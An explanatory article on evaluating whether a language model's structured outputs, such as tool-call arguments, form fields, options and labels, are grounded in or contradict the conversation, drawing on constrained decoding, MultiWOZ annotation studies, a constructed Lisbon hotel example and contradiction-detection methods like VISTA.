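# Checking whether a model's options, labels and values come from the conversation

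## Structured content in a conversation, and what can go wrong with it

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a chat application, much of that text is prose for the user to read. The rest is structured content: options to click, form fields, labels, tables, charts, and requests to other software. The application parses this content and acts on it, so each value has to be in a named field and have the right type.

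Evaluators of structured content check where each value came from. The source may be the user's messages, the assistant's earlier messages, or search or database results in the conversation. A value may also have no source in the conversation, or conflict with something in it. Evaluators also compare the structured content with the prose beside it, since a reply can contain two different answers to the same question.

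### How a model comes to emit fields, options and tool calls

The model generates a form as text, in the same stream of tokens as its sentences, and the application recognises that text and draws the form from it. The usual notation is JSON, which pairs names with values, as in `"nights": 2`. Each named place that holds a value is a field (older research on dialogue systems called it a slot). The developer writes a schema, which specifies the fields an output must or may have and the values each may take. Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, includes a schema for a hotel search with three fields: `city` (text), `check_in` (a date) and `guests` (a whole number from 1 to 4). The schema requires `city` and `check_in`, makes `guests` optional and allows no other fields.

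That schema belongs to a tool, meaning a function in other software that the model can ask an application to run. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* illustrates the full exchange with a weather lookup. The application sends the model the user's question about the weather in San Francisco, along with the tool's name, description and schema. The model replies with a tool call containing the tool's name and its arguments (the values for its fields), here the location "San Francisco, CA". The application runs the lookup and sends back the result, "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", and the model then writes a sentence for the user. Even in this simple example, the model supplied the state, which the user never typed, because the field's description specifies a city and state.

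Developers can also apply a schema to the reply itself. OpenAI's current developer guide recommends this when an application needs to display parts of an answer separately, as a mathematics tutor might do with the steps of a solution. A schema can also describe a whole screen. One example in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) builds interfaces out of nested components, each with a type and a label. The type must come from a list of six, including "button", "field" and "form", but the label is free text. When a button offers the user a choice, its label is therefore a string that the model wrote, and the list of permitted types doesn't limit what that string contains.

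### What constrained decoding guarantees

A model may break a schema even when the schema is in its instructions, by leaving out a field or writing a number as a word. Training reduces the problem without removing it. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a model trained to follow complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time on its benchmark, compared with less than 40% for an older model. To reach 100%, the company added constrained decoding, a method that blocks every token that would break the schema.

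Software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. After each token, it uses the grammar to work out which tokens can legally come next and sets the probability of all others to zero. OpenAI illustrates this with a schema that has a single numeric field called "value". The first token can be an opening brace, but once the model has written `{"val`, another opening brace is not allowed. When the model reaches the value itself, it can write digits but cannot begin a word.

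The calculation is short. Let p(t) be the model's own probability for the next token t, and let A be the set of tokens that the grammar allows at that point. The model then samples from

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in A, if t is in A; and p′(t) = 0 otherwise.

The conversation enters this formula only through p, and the schema enters only through A. The grammar therefore allows any well-formed value, whether or not the user mentioned it. Anthropic's documentation describes a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. Without the constraint, Claude might write "two" or "2" as text; with it, the field holds the number 2. But the constraint would also allow 3. A developer can reduce this risk by listing the permitted values in the schema, such as the hotel names a search has just returned, so that no other name can appear. For ordinary text, number and date fields,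 the schema guarantees that a value has the right form, but not that it came from the conversation.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists exceptions even to the guarantee of form. The model may refuse the request, the reply may hit its length limit before the JSON is complete, and a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalisation.

Several experiments have measured form and content separately. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran five small models on 14 tasks with and without constrained decoding. Without it, four of the five broke the schema on some tasks, and the weakest two matched it only 78.6% of the time. With it, all five reached 100%. Constrained decoding also fixed some apparent content errors that were errors of form. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", and the values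 were right once the decoder forced a number. Other content errors remained. One task called for a web search and an email, and the smallest model produced only the search under every condition. This output passed because the schema required at least one call, not both. A slightly larger model produced both calls, and the scoring program gave it full marks even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

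Fourteen hand-written tasks are too few to show how common such failures are, but a larger public test of tool calls, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, gives similar results. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, took samples from it and checked whether each call named the expected function with the expected arguments. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema left their share of correct calls unchanged at about 55%. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing it raised valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma thinks this gain in correct calls probably came from calls that had the right content but were malformed.

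All of these are small models. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by giving each a source text, a question and a schema to fill. On written sources, GPT-5.4 matched the schema in 99.97% of cases, but only 82.5% of its individual values exactly matched the reference answer, and the best model reached 83.0%. On meeting transcripts, the best score was 23.7%. The scoring is strict enough to count "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American", and to count correct items as wrong if they are in a different order, so the missing 17% is not all unsupported content. Newer models may well score higher. Still, turning on schema enforcement for three of the models changed exact-value scores on the meeting transcripts by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the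 gap between matching the schema and getting the values right. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this outcome "wrong answer, valid schema".

### Faithfulness to the conversation and truth in the world

Researchers who study hallucination, the production of false or unsupported content by language models, distinguish two ways an output can be wrong. It fails on factuality when it conflicts with the real world, and on faithfulness when it "contradicts, ignores, or fabricates information relative to the provided input context" (*Context-Fidelity Boosting*, 2026). *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the agency rejected it. A reader can tell that the summary is unfaithful by checking it against the article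 alone.

The two standards can give different results. If the article had been mistaken, a summary that repeated the mistake would be faithful but false. If the model added a correct detail about the vaccine from its training data, the detail would be true but unsupported by the article. Whether such an addition is a fault depends on the task. *HAD* (2025), which sorts hallucinations into eleven types, counts unsupported information as an error only where the task requires strict adherence to the given context. Unsupported information would therefore be an error in a booking form but not in a brainstormed list of café names.

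For structured content in a conversation, faithfulness is usually the more useful standard, and for many fields it is the only one available. For example, the number of nights a user wants to stay in Lisbon can only be checked against what the user said. Prices and opening hours can also be checked against outside sources, but an evaluator with a transcript can compare them with the search results without finding out what a hotel really charges.

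A value is grounded if the conversation up to that point states it, or if it can be derived from the conversation under a stated rule. The rule needs to be specified carefully because the test depends on it. A value is invented if nothing in the conversation supports it, even if it happens to be true. A value is contradicted if it conflicts with something in the conversation that still holds.

### A constructed example: the Lisbon hotel card

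The following conversation is constructed, with more faults in one reply than a real system would normally produce. A user asks an assistant for a hotel in Lisbon from 14 May, for two nights, at under 150 euros a night. The assistant calls a search tool, which returns three hotels: Alta at 120 euros, Ribeira at 140 and Norte at 135. The user then changes the stay to three nights. The assistant writes "Here are your three hotels in Lisbon for three nights, all under 150 euros", and beneath the sentence the application shows a card that it has drawn from this output:

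```
{
  "city": "Lisbon",
  "check_in": "2027-05-14",
  "nights": 2,
  "breakfast_included": true,
  "options": [
    {"name": "Alta",    "price_eur": 120},
    {"name": "Ribeira", "price_eur": 104},
    {"name": "Mar",     "price_eur": 130}
  ]
}
```

The user named the city, and the search returned Alta at 120 euros, so those parts are sound. The check-in date is a derived value because the user gave only a day and a month. The year is grounded only if a rule supplies it, such as taking the next 14 May after the date of the conversation. The remaining content has six faults.

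| Fault | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated value | The conversation supplied the value and later replaced it | The card has 2 nights; the user changed the stay to three |
| Contradicted price | The price is incompatible with one that still holds | Ribeira costs 104 euros on the card and 140 in the search result |
| Invented option | The conversation gives no support for one of the choices | The search returned no hotel called Mar |
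| Invented field value | The conversation gives no support for what a field holds | Neither the user nor the search mentioned breakfast |
| Omission | The conversation supplied something that the output needed and left out | Norte, at 135 euros, is missing |
| Disagreement between prose and card | Two parts of the same reply are incompatible | The sentence has three nights and the card has two |

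Most of these problems have counterparts in the general research on hallucination. The types in *HAD* include contradiction with the input, baseless information, omission, and a broader class for inconsistencies within the output. An outdated value is a special case of contradiction. It is awkward to detect because the user did ask for two nights, so a program that searches the transcript for that value will find it.

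The faults also differ in what a checker has to look at. An evaluator who checks each value on the card against the conversation will catch Mar and the breakfast but miss Norte, which isn't on the card. Comparing the sentence with the card is enough to find the disagreement over nights, but not to tell which of the two is right. Breakfast may in fact be included at every hotel in the list, in which case the field is true even though the model invented it.

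### Why such errors matter

Every value on the card would pass a format check. The number of nights is a whole number, breakfast is true or false, each option has a name and a price, and 104 euros even falls within the budget. The companies that sell structured output warn developers about exactly this. Google's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for its Gemini models, tells them to validate values in their own applications and to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs". Anthropic's documentation shows what a guess can look like: when a user asks only "What's the weather?", Claude may call the weather tool for New York, although its larger Opus models are much more likely to ask for the location. (Whether mandatory fields make such guesses more frequent is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

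People can't easily catch the errors either, because a plausible value in the right field looks as if it came from the conversation. Singh and colleagues describe a meeting about a product for people aged "15 to 35 years" from which a model extracted "25 to 35", an error nobody could notice without going back to the transcript. The user in Lisbon has even less chance of noticing an error, because applications often hide raw search results, and that user cannot see that Norte was an option.

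If the user clicks on Ribeira, the application may pass 104 euros and two nights to a booking system, which has no access to the conversation and so can't check the values against it. The user ends up a night short or discovers the real price at the hotel desk. The card can also affect the rest of the conversation. In the round trip that Anthropic documents, the application sends the assistant's earlier output back to the model with the next request, so the invented hotel and the wrong price become part of the input for the model's next reply.

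## When a value counts as grounded in the conversation

In the Lisbon example, the user gave a day and a month, but the card also shows a year. One evaluator might accept the year as obvious while another marks it as invented, even though both read the transcript correctly. They disagree about how far a value may go beyond the words in the conversation. Evaluators have to settle that before they grade, because it affects how many invented values they find.

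### A relation between value, field and conversation

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the origin of a tool-call argument as a source plus a transformation. The source is a piece of text, such as a line in a search result. The transformation copies that text, changes its format or infers a new value from it.

This description can be turned into an exact definition. Let C be the conversation up to the point where the model writes its output, and let R be a list of rules that the evaluator has written down in advance. A value v is grounded for a field f if C contains a source e that meets three conditions:

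1. The source e is about f and comes from a party that can settle f.
2. Some rule r in R turns the source into the value, so that r(e) = v.
3. Nothing later in C has replaced e. (Conflicts between turns raise problems of their own.)

The definition has to mention the field because the same words can support one field and not another. If a user asks for two nights and the card shows two guests, the number two appears in the conversation, but nothing the user said supports the guest count.

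The right source for a value also depends on the field. The number of nights should come from the user, and a price should come from the search result. If the user guesses that Ribeira costs about 100 euros but the search result lists it at 140, the price field should contain 140. The user also hasn't chosen Alta just because it appears in a search result.

Defaults need an exception because they don't come from the conversation. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a user asks for a picture of a man in a red dress without mentioning quality, and the call sets quality to "high", the default in the image tool's schema. An evaluator can treat such a value as grounded if the list R includes a rule to use the schema's default when the user doesn't mention the field.

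### The strict rule and the permissive rule

Under the strict rule, a value counts only if the conversation states it explicitly. *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-calling agents, includes a prompt that tells a judge, a language model that grades another model's output, to accept only values that appear verbatim in the allowed sources. The prompt rules out common sense, typical defaults and "obvious" values unless a source mentions them. *Agent Parameter Extraction*, a template from the monitoring software company Arize, likewise has the judge label a call incorrect if any value is inferred.

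The strict rule is easy to apply consistently, and a program can do much of the checking by searching for the string. The rule also doesn't excuse a guess for being obvious.

People don't speak in the formats that software needs. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*, a page of documentation for its Foundry platform, has a sample conversation in which a user wants to fly "next Monday". The tool's schema specifies a date in year-month-day form, but the sample call contains the words "next Monday". Those words pass a strict grounding test but break the format, while the date that the tool needs would fail the test. The *CAST* prompt also tells the judge to enforce formats, treats all arguments as required and counts "unknown" as a missing value, so no answer would pass if the calendar date appears nowhere in the sources.

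Ma and colleagues give some idea of how many good values a text search can miss. In a benchmark of financial queries, they looked for each argument value in the conversation and allowed for changes of format. Of the values with no match, 45% were still correct according to the reference answers. (The researchers had made the wrong values themselves by altering correct calls, so the proportion in real use could be quite different.)

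The permissive rule also accepts values that a reader could reasonably derive, for instance by changing the format or doing simple arithmetic. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has an evaluator that fails "incorrectly inferred" values, which suggests that correctly inferred ones can pass. The permissive rule is closer to how people talk, since a user who says "tomorrow" has specified a date and would be annoyed to be asked for one.

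Its weakness is that people disagree about what is reasonable. *Multi-domain Dialogue State Tracking as Dynamic Knowledge Graph Enhanced Question Answering* (Zhou and Small, 2019) gives an example from a human-labelled set of booking dialogues. The user wrote "I need a train to Cambridge on Tuesday" and later asked the assistant to book the 15:39. The annotator recorded a booking for one person. Zhou and Small's model left the number of people blank, and they counted this as a failure to understand an implication. But the user never gave a number, and someone travelling with a child could have written the same message.

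The two rules are the extremes of a choice about R. A strict evaluator's list contains only copying, while a permissive evaluator's list has no clear end. A written list between the two might include changes of format, calendar arithmetic from a known date, and references such as "the same hotel". Each entry should give exactly one answer for a given source and should not settle anything the user left open. The case for both requirements comes largely from a dataset that researchers had to correct repeatedly.

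### What human annotators invented in MultiWOZ

Dialogue state tracking is an older research problem in which a program records what a user has asked for, turn by turn. This record, called the dialogue state, consists of slots (fields) and their values. Much of the research used MultiWOZ, a collection of more than 10,000 written dialogues about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar services. Pairs of paid workers wrote the dialogues. One played the user, and the other played the assistant, searched a database and filled in the state after each user message, partly by typing free text.

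The second worker often filled it in wrongly. In *MultiWOZ 2.1*, Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019) had new annotators go through the dialogues, and the corrections changed over 32% of the state annotations across 40% of the turns. Some of the original errors put words from the dialogue in the wrong slot. For example, when a user wanted to leave on Thursday, the state had "Thursday" as the departure time.

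In *MultiWOZ 2.2*, Zang, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) found that many errors remained. They defined hallucinated values as those present in the dialogue state "without being specified in the dialogue history", and counted them in 3,128 turns across 948 dialogues, or about one dialogue in eleven. All of these values came from human annotators, who can also add plausible content when they have a form to fill. A tracking model that correctly left such a slot empty would have been marked wrong.

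Zang and colleagues sorted the values into four kinds. The first, early markup, is a value that the assistant mentions only later. For example, a user asks for a moderately priced British restaurant, and the state already contains the name One Seven, which the assistant suggests in its next message. A checker that searches the whole transcript will find the name and miss the error, so the search has to stop at the turn where the value first appears in the state.

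Other values came from the database and appear nowhere in the dialogue. In one case, a user asks for the address of the hospital in Cambridge, and the state lists the "acute medical assessment unit" as the department. The user didn't ask for that department, though it may well exist. In a current chat application, the search results are part of the conversation, so a text search would find this value and pass it. An evaluator would have to notice that the field records what the user wants, which can't be determined from a database.

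The third kind was typing errors, such as a state that has 15:00 when the user wants a table at 5:00. For misspelt names, Zang and colleagues used a text search that tolerates small differences, so that "el shaddia" can match "el shaddai". The same tolerance would be dangerous for numbers, because one extra character can change a booking by ten hours.

The last kind, implicit time processing, is the most instructive for derived values. A user has a restaurant booking at 11:00 and wants a taxi that arrives by then. The annotator wrote 10:45, presumably to leave some spare time, and Zang and colleagues changed it to 11:00. In another dialogue, a train time of 12:08 became 12:15. Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021), in *MultiWOZ 2.4*, found the same habit when a user wanted a train after 10:00 and the state had 10:15. They called such adjustments reasonable but copied the stated time because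 nobody could say what the right offset was. Ten minutes would have been as defensible as fifteen, so the user's words did not determine the value.

Ye and colleagues corrected the validation and test portions again and changed the state in 41% of turns. One of the two most frequent errors was a value that nobody had mentioned. For example, annotators had recorded that a user didn't care about hotel internet when the user had only said "I am planning a trip in Cambridge." With the corrections, joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which a model gets every slot right, rose from 49.0% to 61.9% for one model and from 56.4% to 73.6% for another. Part of the increase came from fixing missing values and inconsistent spellings, not just from removing invented values. Still, a model's score can depend heavily on what the annotators accepted as part of the conversation.

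Some disagreements remained even after this round, because explicit wording doesn't always determine a slot's value. One slot, for accommodation type, allowed "hotel" or "guest house". When a user asks for "a hotel with 4 stars", the word matches exactly, but the user may mean any place to stay. Another user wrote that the hotel "does not need to have internet though", which could mean no internet or no preference.

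### Dates, codes and half-specified times

A date computed from "tomorrow" is grounded if the conversation contains today's date, for instance in a system message or a timestamp, because adding one day gives only one answer. Without today's date, the model has to guess, and the result is ungrounded even if it turns out to be right. "Next Monday" is harder, because some people use it for the coming Monday and others for the one after. An evaluator can write down a convention, but an assistant about to book a flight would do better to confirm the date.

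If the model copies "tomorrow" into a field that needs a calendar date, the tool may reject the call, but the model hasn't invented anything. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) classifies this as a format failure and doesn't count it as a hallucination. Microsoft also lists groundedness and format as separate criteria for tool inputs. Separating them makes the problem easier to fix, because an invented date and an unconverted one have different causes.

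A value the user never typed can still be grounded in the conversation if the model uses outside knowledge only to translate what the user said. Suppose a user wants to fly to Lisbon and the model writes LIS. A standard table pairs that code with the city's one main airport, so a lookup rule gives a single answer. But London has several airports, so if a user asks for London and the model writes LHR, the code for Heathrow, it has made a choice for the user that the city name doesn't support.

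A similar test applies when a schema permits only a few values. In MultiWOZ, one user wanted a hotel for about $100 a night, but the price slot allowed only "cheap", "moderate" and "expensive". Zang and colleagues recorded "unknown" because no rule connected the amount to a category. If a published table had assigned price ranges to the categories, the category would have been a derived value.

Sometimes a user supplies only part of what a field needs. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh describe a user who specifies "2 PM" when the schema requires a full date and time. The agent keeps the time and makes up the date. If a grader treats the result as a single value, it may accept the whole field because the time came from the user. Checking the two parts separately shows that the time is grounded but the date is invented, so the field as a whole fails.

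A value can also come from another field. If a user wants a taxi "from the museum to the restaurant", the destination is the name of a restaurant that came up earlier. Zang and colleagues annotated such cases with a link to the slot that supplied the value, so a reader can follow the links back to the original words. An evaluator can use the same method for "the same hotel" or "those dates", if the phrase can refer to only one thing.

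### Proposed and accepted values

Assistants often suggest values that the user hasn't mentioned, and a suggestion shouldn't count as the user's choice until the user accepts it. Zang and colleagues removed early markups for this reason. How a suggestion can be used depends on the field. A hotel from the search results can appear among the options on a card before anyone has chosen it, but not as the hotel to book.

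It is often unclear whether a value counts as grounded when the assistant suggests it and the user accepts. For example, an assistant recommends a restaurant called Little Seoul and asks whether to make a reservation, and the user answers "yes, please". The restaurant's name could then go into the state, but Zhou and Small found that MultiWOZ annotators added values accepted in this way only about half the time. This inconsistency accounted for 28% of their model's errors on MultiWOZ 2.1, the same share as outright labeling mistakes.

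One "yes" can also cover several things. Zang and colleagues compare two dialogues in which a user agrees to book a train that the assistant has described. One annotator recorded the arrival time as something the user wanted, and the other didn't. A workable rule is that a user who says "yes" accepts what the question proposed. If the assistant asks "Shall I book Alta for three nights with breakfast?", the user accepts the hotel, the nights and the breakfast. If the assistant mentions that Alta has a pool and then asks whether to book the hotel, the user accepts only the hotel. The search result can support the pool as a fact about Alta, but not as something the user required.

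Ye and colleagues used a different convention. They generally removed values that only the assistant had mentioned, but they kept a place's name if the user asked for more information about it, such as its postcode. This makes the labels consistent and helps a system keep track of which place the user means. It would be a poor rule for bookings, because a user can ask about a place without agreeing to book it. In one dialogue that Zhou and Small quote, the assistant offers to book a restaurant called Prezzo, and the user declines and then asks for its postcode.

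### Correct guesses and drafted text

Under Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's definition, a value is a hallucination if the user never supplied it, explicitly or implicitly, even if the model guessed it correctly. *InteractionBench* (2026), a test of voice systems, applies the same standard to spoken answers. Each test conversation comes with a record of what the user has established and what they never gave. In one, the user asks which store to go to for the items on a list without having named a store, and the expected answer is "You haven't said yet." A system that names a store fails even if that store sells everything on the list.

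This standard fits some fields less well than others. If a user writes "Send an email about X", the tool needs a subject and a body, and the user has written neither. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's detector marks both as ungrounded, although they acknowledge that human judges might accept them. The detector does accept new text for tasks that require it, such as summarising.

The stricter verdict seems wrong for most emails, because someone who asks for an email about a topic has also asked the model to choose the words, though not the facts. If the user wants to tell a colleague that a meeting has moved, the model can write "Change to our meeting" as the subject, but it cannot add a new time that nobody gave. A grader can check each factual statement in such a field without judging the wording. Whether the user should see the draft before the model sends it is a separate question about permission.

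### Interpretive labels

Some fields contain a judgement about the conversation, such as a label recording that the customer was annoyed. Few customers say they are annoyed, so a strict rule would reject nearly every such label, while a permissive rule could allow almost any.

In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for Cresta, which makes contact-centre software. The software uses language models to answer questions about customer calls with one-sentence claims, for example that a customer chose a dental plan because it covered a specific dentist. When two annotators judged such claims without guidance, their agreement was only 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

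The researchers then wrote a three-step procedure: decompose, decouple and detach. Annotators first break the claim into its smallest pieces of information. They then separate concrete words, such as "plan" and "dentist", from interpretive ones, such as "chose" or "satisfied". Concrete words must be mentioned explicitly in the conversation, but interpretive words can rest on something the customer implied. Finally, annotators check the relation between the pieces separately from the words, in this case whether the dentist was the reason for the choice. A claim passes only if every part does. In the dental example, the customer mentions a particular dentist and then asks to make the change, which the annotators accepted as implied evidence of the reason.

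With this procedure, agreement rose to 0.58. It reached 0.82 only after the researchers removed claims that people could reasonably judge either way, mostly about feelings or causes. For example, the annotators agreed that "That's great news!" showed satisfaction, but disagreed about whether a customer who said "I'm concerned because I haven't received my VividCare Essentials Card yet" was frustrated. A deployed system still has to label claims like the ones the researchers removed.

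The final dataset has 410 claims about synthetic conversations, 345 supported and 65 unsupported. Shin and colleagues tested 17 models on finding the unsupported claims, scoring them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms. They compared a short prompt with one that spelled out the procedure, and both asked for written reasoning. With the longer prompt, OpenAI's o1 improved from 0.80 to 0.86 and GPT-4o from 0.76 to 0.84, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 0.82 to 0.76. The researchers had adjusted the longer prompt's format only for o1, which may explain the difference. Newer models may also respond differently. On this evidence, detailed instructions make the standard clearer to people but don't reliably help a model apply it.

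The prompt also instructs the judge to accept an interpretation such as "annoyed" on minimal implicit evidence. If a customer discusses a slow delivery and then asks how to file a complaint, the judge should conclude that the delivery annoyed the customer. It probably did, though some people file complaints calmly. A developer can avoid this dispute by defining the label, for instance as "the customer complains or expresses displeasure". The request to file a complaint then meets the definition, and graders don't have to guess at the customer's feelings. Where no definition exists and careful graders disagree, "undetermined" is a more accurate verdict than "grounded" or "invented".

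### A grading procedure, applied to the hotel card

A grader can apply the definition to one field at a time in six steps:

1. Decide what can settle the field. For a wish or decision it is the user, for a fact about a product it is usually a tool result, and for a label it is a written definition. For drafted text, check only the factual statements.
2. Split the value into parts that could be wrong separately.
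3. Look for a source for each part, using only the conversation before the output. If the field records a wish or decision and the assistant mentioned the value first, look for the user's acceptance.
4. If the source doesn't contain the part word for word, look for a rule on the list that produces this value and no other.
5. If a source and a rule support the part, check that no later turn has replaced the source. If none has, the part is grounded. If one has, the part is contradicted.
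6. If nothing supports the part, mark it contradicted where a source that still holds gives a different answer, and invented where the conversation is silent. Use "undetermined" where the source has two reasonable readings.

The city on the Lisbon card is clearly grounded in the conversation. The choice of city belongs to the user, the user named Lisbon before the card appeared, and the card copies what the user said. The later change to three nights didn't affect the city.

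The day and month of the check-in date come from "14 May" by a change of format, and the year depends on the rule about the next 14 May. If the conversation took place in December 2026 and the application gave the model that date, the rule produces 2027 and the whole value is grounded. If the model had no date to work from, it invented the year, so the field fails even though the day and month are grounded.

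The first step is difficult for `breakfast_included`, because the field could record what the user wants or what the hotels provide. The conversation doesn't mention breakfast, so the value is invented on either reading. A default in the schema could support the value only as a search preference, since a developer can decide that the application will look for rooms with breakfast unless the user objects. A statement that Alta or Ribeira serves breakfast would still need a search result.

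## When an output contradicts what was said earlier

On the hotel card, the breakfast value is invented, while Ribeira's price contradicts the conversation. The application can usually replace a contradicted value with the right one from the conversation, but there may be nothing to replace an invented value with, so the assistant has to ask the user, search again or leave the field empty.

To call a value contradicted, a checker has to find the statement it conflicts with. If the checker misses that statement, the value appears only unsupported. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this distinction by inserting errors into faithful replies in conversations about Korean financial documents. GPT-5 labelled 110 of the 158 contradictory replies correctly, passed 24 as faithful and called 20 "unverifiable", the label for claims that the documents don't support.

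Contradictions also seem to be rarer than unverifiable outputs. Cho and colleagues report a field test of a financial chatbot in which experts confirmed 224 hallucinations, of which 82 were unverifiable and 45 contradictory. Only 11 of the 45 contradicted the earlier dialogue. But that chatbot used documents to answer questions. Users of a booking assistant change their plans, which gives the assistant more chances to contradict them.

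### A record of what currently holds

A transcript keeps everything that anyone said, including what the user later took back. A checker therefore needs a separate record, H(f, t), of the value that holds for each field f after turn t and the message that set it. On most turns H(f, t) = H(f, t − 1), because the record changes only when someone who can settle the field says something new about it. The card's value v for field f is contradicted if H(f, t) contains something incompatible with v, and invented if H(f, t) is empty and no rule supplies v.

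For the `nights` field in the Lisbon conversation, the record develops as follows:

| Turn | Value that holds | Value no longer in force |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for two nights from 14 May | 2, from the user's first message | None |
| The assistant searches and gets three hotels | 2, unchanged | None |
| The user changes the stay to three nights | 3, from the user's second message | 2 |
| The assistant writes its sentence and the card | 3, unchanged | 2 |

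The card has 2, so it contradicts the record. A text search would still pass it, because the search finds 2 in the user's first message but doesn't check whether that value still applies.

Searching backwards from the card and taking the most recent number of nights would fix this case. The same approach would fail on an example in *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language test of long conversations. As a user sets prices for a software subscription, the basic plan's monthly fee starts at 99, drops to 79, rises to 129 and returns to 99 when the user decides to go back to the original price. If the user doesn't repeat the number, the latest fee in the transcript is 129. The user also rejects two proposals in the same conversation, so a recent figure may never have taken effect.

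Users can also withdraw a condition without replacing it. If the user in Lisbon writes "forget the 150 limit", the limit should be recorded as "none" rather than left blank, because the user has settled the question. An assistant that still filters at 150 euros contradicts the user, and one that filters at 200 has invented a limit.

The checker also has to account for users narrowing a request. Suppose the user lowers the limit to 130 euros. Ribeira at 140 and Norte at 135 no longer qualify, although their prices haven't changed. A new card that included either hotel would contradict the user, even if every price on it matched the search result.

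A correction can also affect fields that the user didn't mention. At 120 euros a night, Alta costs 240 euros for two nights and 360 for three, so a field for the total price has to change with the number of nights. In the subscription example, the annual price is the monthly fee times 12 times a discount factor. With a fee of 99 and a factor of 0.85, the annual price is 1,009.80. If the model had calculated it while the fee was 129, it would have got 1,315.80 and would have to recalculate after the user went back to 99. In the Lisbon example, the assistant also ran its search before the user added a night, so the results may not show whether the hotels have a room for the third night.

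### Early datasets of contradictions

Researchers first studied contradiction in dialogue because chatbots made inconsistent claims about themselves. A bot might mention its dog, then deny having any pets a few messages later. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2019), Welleck and colleagues took sentences from conversations in which people played characters with short written profiles. Annotators linked each sentence to a triple, such as "I", "have a pet", "dog". The researchers used these triples to label pairs of sentences as supporting each other, contradicting each other or neither.

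DECODE, a dataset Nie and colleagues published in 2021, used whole dialogues. Crowd workers continued an existing dialogue with a message that contradicted something the same speaker had said, and marked the earlier messages involved. Researchers can use these marks to test whether a classifier has found the actual conflict.

Both datasets concern speakers who contradict themselves, so the earlier statement normally still holds. Labels on pairs of sentences also don't record which sentence came first. "I want two nights" and "I want three nights" are incompatible in either order, but a booking assistant has to identify the later one.

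### How VISTA checks claims against a growing store

VISTA, a more recent method, builds a record as the conversation goes on. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, designed it for assistants that retrieve a document before each reply. A language model carries out these steps for every assistant message:

1. It lists the claims in the message, using the earlier dialogue to work out what words such as "it" refer to. The list includes presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields a claim about embroidery and a claim about what the assistant knew.
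2. It compares each claim with the retrieved document and with a store of claims from earlier turns. A claim counts as verified only if one of these directly supports it.
3. It sorts the remaining claims into four categories: contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (mainly opinions and personal experiences) and abstention, where the assistant declines to answer or expresses uncertainty.
4. It adds the verified and out-of-scope claims to the store and leaves out the rest.

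A document that describes Big Science Park as outdoors contradicts the claim that it is an indoor laboratory. But a document that discusses only one team, the Cleveland Guardians, is not evidence that they are Ohio's only baseball team. The store includes opinions because a speaker can contradict them later.

The store helps when a reply relies on something from an earlier turn. In one conversation, the assistant says people called Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll. It later compares him with Michael Jackson, but the document for that turn covers only Jackson. VISTA can use the store to verify the claim about Elvis, which it would otherwise mark as lacking evidence.

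To test the categories, Lewis and colleagues had three linguistics students label claims from 140 conversations in four existing datasets. The students' agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the 888 claims in the final set, 418 were verifiable, 227 were out of scope, 213 lacked evidence, 22 were abstentions and only 8 (0.9%) were contradicted. The researchers had deliberately included 20 conversations in which a model running VISTA had reported a contradiction, so the students apparently rejected most of those reports.

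The students also disagreed with the datasets' original labels in 26.4% of turns. In most of these disagreements (52 turns), the students found an unverifiable claim where the dataset had none. In 34 of the 52, a claim was unsupported or contradicted, which looks like a plain labelling error. The other 18 involved opinions or uncertainty, where the right label depends on how strict the instructions are. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that checking one claim at a time may have made the students check more closely, and that different instructions may explain part of the disagreement.

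### What dialogue context adds

Eight contradictions are too few to measure how well VISTA finds them, so the researchers sampled 500 dialogues from a separate collection. In half of them, a participant's reply contradicts something they said earlier. The dialogues have no retrieved documents. The researchers ran VISTA in its normal form, in which the model that verifies claims is given the store but not the dialogue. They also ran a second version that adds the full dialogue to the verification and sorting steps, the same version without the store, and a judge that only read the conversation. The table gives the F1 scores for finding contradictions.

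| Model | Normal VISTA | With dialogue | With dialogue, no store | Simple judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

Every model did better when given the dialogue, mostly because it found contradictions it had missed before. GPT-5 found 15% of the contradictions without the dialogue and 86% with it. Claims are hard to compare in isolation. In one example, the assistant has a brother in the city according to one claim and a brother out of town according to another. These could both be true if there were two brothers, but the conversation makes clear that there is only one.

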